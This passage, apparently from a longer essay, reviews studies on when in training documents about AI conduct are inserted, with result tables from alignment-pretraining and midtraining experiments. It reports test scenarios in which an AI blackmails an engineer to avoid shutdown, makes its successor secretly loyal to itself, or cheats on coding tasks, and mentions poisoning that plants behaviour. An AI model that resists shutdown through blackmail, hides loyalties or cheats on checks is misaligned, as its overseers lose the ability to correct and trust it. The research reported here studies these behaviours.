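Wang and colleagues saw a related difference in a small language model trained on a collection of Wikipedia articles in three passes. They tested the model on an exact copy of a training passage about a military video game and looked for the training text that most influenced its predictions. After the first pass, the most influential text was a passage about the history of a war. After the second and third passes, it was the video game passage itself. By their account, the video game passage had come during the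 low-influence phase of the first pass, so later text soon reduced its effect.

Behaviour can fade as well as wording. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened behaviour they had planted in a model. Early learning lasts better when later text keeps using it, as with grammar, or when later training leaves its features unchanged, as in Feng and colleagues' theory. The exact wording of a page that appears once has neither advantage. However, Eichin and colleagues found that many passages with more copies begin to separate from ordinary text very early in Pythia's training.

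About one page in 700 falls in the warm-up of the smaller Olmo 3 model. If the footbridge page were one of them, it would help the model learn how English sentences and historical accounts work, but almost any other well-written page could have done the same. The year the bridge opened and the historian's sentences distinguish this page from others, and the model could lose them over the more than one million steps that follow.

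## Texts about AI inserted early, late or throughout

Many different documents can teach a model the same tendency. Some AI companies and safety researchers now produce documents that describe how AI systems behave, hoping that a model trained on them will behave the same way when it acts as an AI assistant. They also have to decide when in training to use these documents.

### Teaching conduct through documents

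Many web pages discuss AI systems that deceive people, seek power or resist being switched off. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such text makes a model more likely to choose these actions itself. They call such choices misaligned, meaning contrary to what the people responsible for the AI want.

Their test has 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. A language model wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook.

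For each article question, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents include news reports, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction, and explain why the AI rejected the alternative. The researchers produced no documents for the textbook questions, to see whether the effect carried over to those questions.

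The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training text. For two of the models, synthetic documents made up about 1% of the data in each stage. For another, a keyword filter removed most discussion of AI from the training data. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
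|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The textbook column shows that the model learned more than the answers to particular questions. But the textbook questions have the same format and cover similar dangers, so they are still close to the training documents.

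Documents less similar to the test questions had a smaller effect. In a separate experiment, Tice and colleagues used 881 million tokens of old novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion. These stories reduced misaligned choices far less than the documents based on the test questions, even though only 500 million tokens of those documents were used in mid-training.

### The same kind of text at three points

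Tice and colleagues also trained models that received the aligned documents later. One received them only during mid-training. Another finished mid-training without them and then trained on an extra billion tokens, half synthetic documents and half repeated mid-training text. All the models then went through the same post-training, without reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the article questions.

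| Aligned documents | Synthetic tokens | Share of the text | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 1% | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Mid-training only | 0.5 billion | 1% | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Extra final stage | 0.5 billion | 50% | 0.9% | 15.2% |

In the base models, later documents had a larger effect, even with about a tenth as much synthetic text. The misaligned documents followed the same pattern. Models chose the misaligned action 51% of the time when these documents appeared throughout, 67% when they appeared only in mid-training and 74% when they came in the extra stage.

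Post-training changed the ranking. The model trained on aligned documents throughout did best, the one with the extra final stage was a close second, and the one that saw the documents only in mid-training had lost much of its advantage.

The two-point gap between the best models is too small to support a conclusion. The standard errors across eight ways of presenting the questions were 1.5 and 0.7 points. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, their scores were 9.3% and 9.4%. Tice and colleagues repeated the comparison with models trained on the filtered text. The model with the extra final stage did better when the prompt gave it no role (11.9% against 15.6%), but the model with documents throughout did better under all three prompts that described it as an AI assistant.

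The arrangements differ more clearly in how much misaligned choices increased during post-training. The base models' prompts told them that they were an AI, so the fairest comparison is with post-trained models that got a similar instruction. In that comparison, misaligned choices rose by 3 percentage points with documents throughout and by about 14 with either late arrangement. This resembles the experiments in which early exposure helped a skill survive later fine-tuning. But a rate that starts at 0.9% can only change much by rising, so some of the rise may have little to do with when the model was trained on the documents.

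### What changed along with position

The model with documents throughout had the same 500 million synthetic tokens in mid-training as the mid-training-only model, plus another 5 billion during pretraining. The additional documents made the base model slightly worse on the test and the post-trained model much better. Their early position could explain this, but so could the total amount of synthetic text, which was eleven times as large. To separate the effects of position and amount, researchers would have to spread 500 million tokens over the whole run, or put all 5.5 billion at the end. They would also need a model that received the documents only early, which Tice and colleagues didn't train.

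The two late arrangements are easier to compare because they used the same amount of synthetic text. The learning rate started from the same peak in both stages and fell to zero along a cosine curve, so the average rate was about the same. But the synthetic documents made up half of the text over about 240 steps in the extra stage, compared with 1% over roughly 12,000 steps in the other arrangement. The extra stage may have worked better because it came last, because the documents were more concentrated, or both.

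The extra stage also raised the learning rate again after mid-training had lowered it to zero. By the last billion tokens of mid-training, the rate had fallen to 0.1% of its peak, so a developer who moved the documents there instead of adding a stage shouldn't expect the result in the last row of the table.

Tice and colleagues trained each arrangement only once, because a full run took about 20,000 GPU-hours. The error figures cover differences in how the questions were worded but not variation between training runs. The questions are much simpler than real work, since the model only chooses between two written actions.

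Some results remain unexplained. The model trained on misaligned documents throughout chose the misaligned action only 27% of the time after post-training, less often than the model trained without any synthetic documents. The models trained on them late stayed at about 45%. The researchers suggest that early bad examples may make the behaviour easier for post-training to correct. But the model trained on them throughout began to improve in the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, while misaligned documents still made up the same share of its text. If early documents simply had a more lasting effect, this model should have stayed more misaligned.

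The findings on persistence also changed between versions. In the first version of *Alignment Pretraining*, posted in December 2025, the synthetic documents appeared only in mid-training. After further fine-tuning on Python and multiple-choice questions, models drifted back towards their behaviour before post-training. In the revised experiments, Tice and colleagues used about six times as much of this fine-tuning text and did not see this drift.

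A reader of the first version asked whether the order of the data mattered, or only its content. The reader guessed that training a finished base model on the same documents would work about as well. The later result from the extra final stage mostly supports that guess.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which describes training a Llama model on documents about compassion, draws mixed lessons from this work. It suggests that late placement may strengthen the documents' effect, but also cites Tice and colleagues for the finding that late placement is somewhat less effective. The revised results support the first statement for base models and the second for post-trained models.

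### Starting safety text at different times

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, studied the timing of text that teaches a model to handle harmful requests. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, using web text that had passed a safety check as the base. They added the safety material to this base at the start, after 20% of the run, after 60%, or never. The material included harmful pages rewritten to explain the danger and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In one version, the researchers also scattered a special warning marker through harmful text.

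The best time to start adding the material depended on how the model produced its answers. With ordinary sampling, which picks each token at random from the ten most likely, starting after 20% or 60% of training gave the safest models, both before and after instruction tuning. Models that never received the material were the least safe before instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best.

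The researchers also tried a method that drafts several continuations and drops those in which the model is most likely to produce the warning marker next. Including the material from the beginning usually worked best with this method. Sam and colleagues suggest that the marker becomes more reliable when a model has longer to learn what it goes with. In support, they found that the models' internal representations separated safe from harmful text more cleanly when the marked text started earlier.

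Position and amount changed together here too. A model that started on the safety mixture 60% of the way through training trained on it for 240 billion tokens, while one that started at the beginning trained on it for all 600 billion. Sam and colleagues argue that timing must matter in itself, because more safety text didn't always make a model safer. But that could also happen if a moderate amount of safety text works better than a large amount.

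Every model that received the safety text kept receiving it until the end. The results are good evidence that a developer can safely wait a while before introducing the text, but they can't show how much of its effect would last if it appeared only early.

### Whether the effect survives later training

In 2026, several companies trained larger models on documents about AI conduct. This training came between pretraining and post-training, so the experiments provide little evidence about early placement. They do test how well a model retains what it learned late in training after even later training on something else.

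In March, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an experiment with a model about the size of the company's o4-mini reasoning model. The researchers trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of the aligned documents from Tice and colleagues, a second on the misaligned ones and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training on mathematics, code and similar tasks, with no safety training.

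On the multiple-choice questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In ordinary conversations, the aligned and misaligned copies behaved about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the copy that had seen neither kind of document. In tasks where the model acted on its own, such as coding problems it could pass only by cheating, average scores did not clearly differ. The researchers suggest that the effect might last better if the documents were inserted earlier, but they didn't test this.

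*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reported better results at Anthropic. The researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character Anthropic wants its models to have, and on stories about AIs that behave well. In a test where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, a large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

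Position can't explain why the effect lasted at Anthropic and faded at OpenAI, since both companies inserted their documents at about the same stage. The later training is a more likely reason. Kutasov and colleagues tested persistence with reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's reinforcement learning trained problem solving. Anthropic's documents also explained the reasons for good conduct in more detail than OpenAI's.

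Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) describes a similar effort with Gemini 3 Flash. Mid-training on documents about the model's traits helped on most behavioural tests, but only after many weeks of failed attempts. Early versions of the model could list the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The researchers suspect that it helped to start from a pretrained model, because the documents could erase some conversational ability from a model that had already learned to chat. They didn't test this separately.

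*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports the most severe test of persistence. In its invented world, an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a model with 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both policies led to the same choice. When the two policies later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

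Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones in which the assistant violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, so fewer than 100,000 tokens had reversed the effect of 190 million. A weaker effect occurred in the other direction, where a model trained on documents about saving money went from choosing the cheapest crew 92% of the time to 46%.

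The model could still describe the charter and claimed to prefer following rules, but it no longer behaved as the documents had taught. In another experiment, which used reinforcement learning instead of example answers, some models quoted phrases from the charter in their reasoning but still chose the cheapest crew.

The documents helped only partly with rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. The 110-billion-weight model followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on documents about the charter. In a 27-billion-weight model, the documents raised the rate from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when Baines and colleagues used general descriptions instead of documents that showed AIs applying the two rules.

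This is strong evidence that later training can override a lesson even when the model learned it late. It is less useful for comparing positions, because the fine-tuning examples came later and also showed the exact task used in the test. A hundred thousand tokens of ordinary conversation would probably not have had the same effect. The setting is also artificial, and the researchers trained most versions only once.

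### How much one author could add

All of these experiments used far more text about AI than most people could write. Suppose one author publishes two million words on how AI systems should behave, or about twenty full-length books. At four tokens for every three words, that is about 2.7 million tokens.

| Synthetic text | Tokens | The author's work as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues, throughout | 5.5 billion | 1 part in 2,000 |
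| Tice and colleagues, either late arrangement | 500 million | 1 part in 190 |
| OpenAI | 340 million | 1 part in 130 |
| Baines and colleagues, main experiment | 190 million | 1 part in 70 |
| Kutasov and colleagues, smallest set of stories | 14 million | 1 part in 5 |

The late dose in the experiments by Tice and colleagues comes to about 190,000 tokens for each of the 2,671 article questions. At that rate, the author's complete works would be enough text for 14 questions. A page as long as the footbridge page would be about one part in 440,000 of the whole dose.

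These shares can't be used to predict the size of the effect, because nobody has shown that it grows in proportion to the amount of text. Tice and colleagues found that their base models usually reached their final rates fairly early in mid-training, so less text might have been enough. But Baines and colleagues saw no change in the behaviour of a model with 4 billion weights after 1, 5 or 50 million tokens of documents.

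A few million tokens can change a model's behaviour under the right conditions. Kutasov and colleagues found that 3 million tokens of conversations in which an assistant advises people on ethical dilemmas reduced misaligned behaviour as much as 85 million tokens of examples written to resemble the test did. But a model had rewritten every answer in the conversations to match the constitution, and the researchers used the conversations in a small fine-tuning stage.

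The author's books would normally be part of a much larger mixture. In a mid-training stage of 50 billion tokens, they would make up about one part in 19,000, compared with one part in 100 for the synthetic documents. All two million words would fill only about two-thirds of one training batch.
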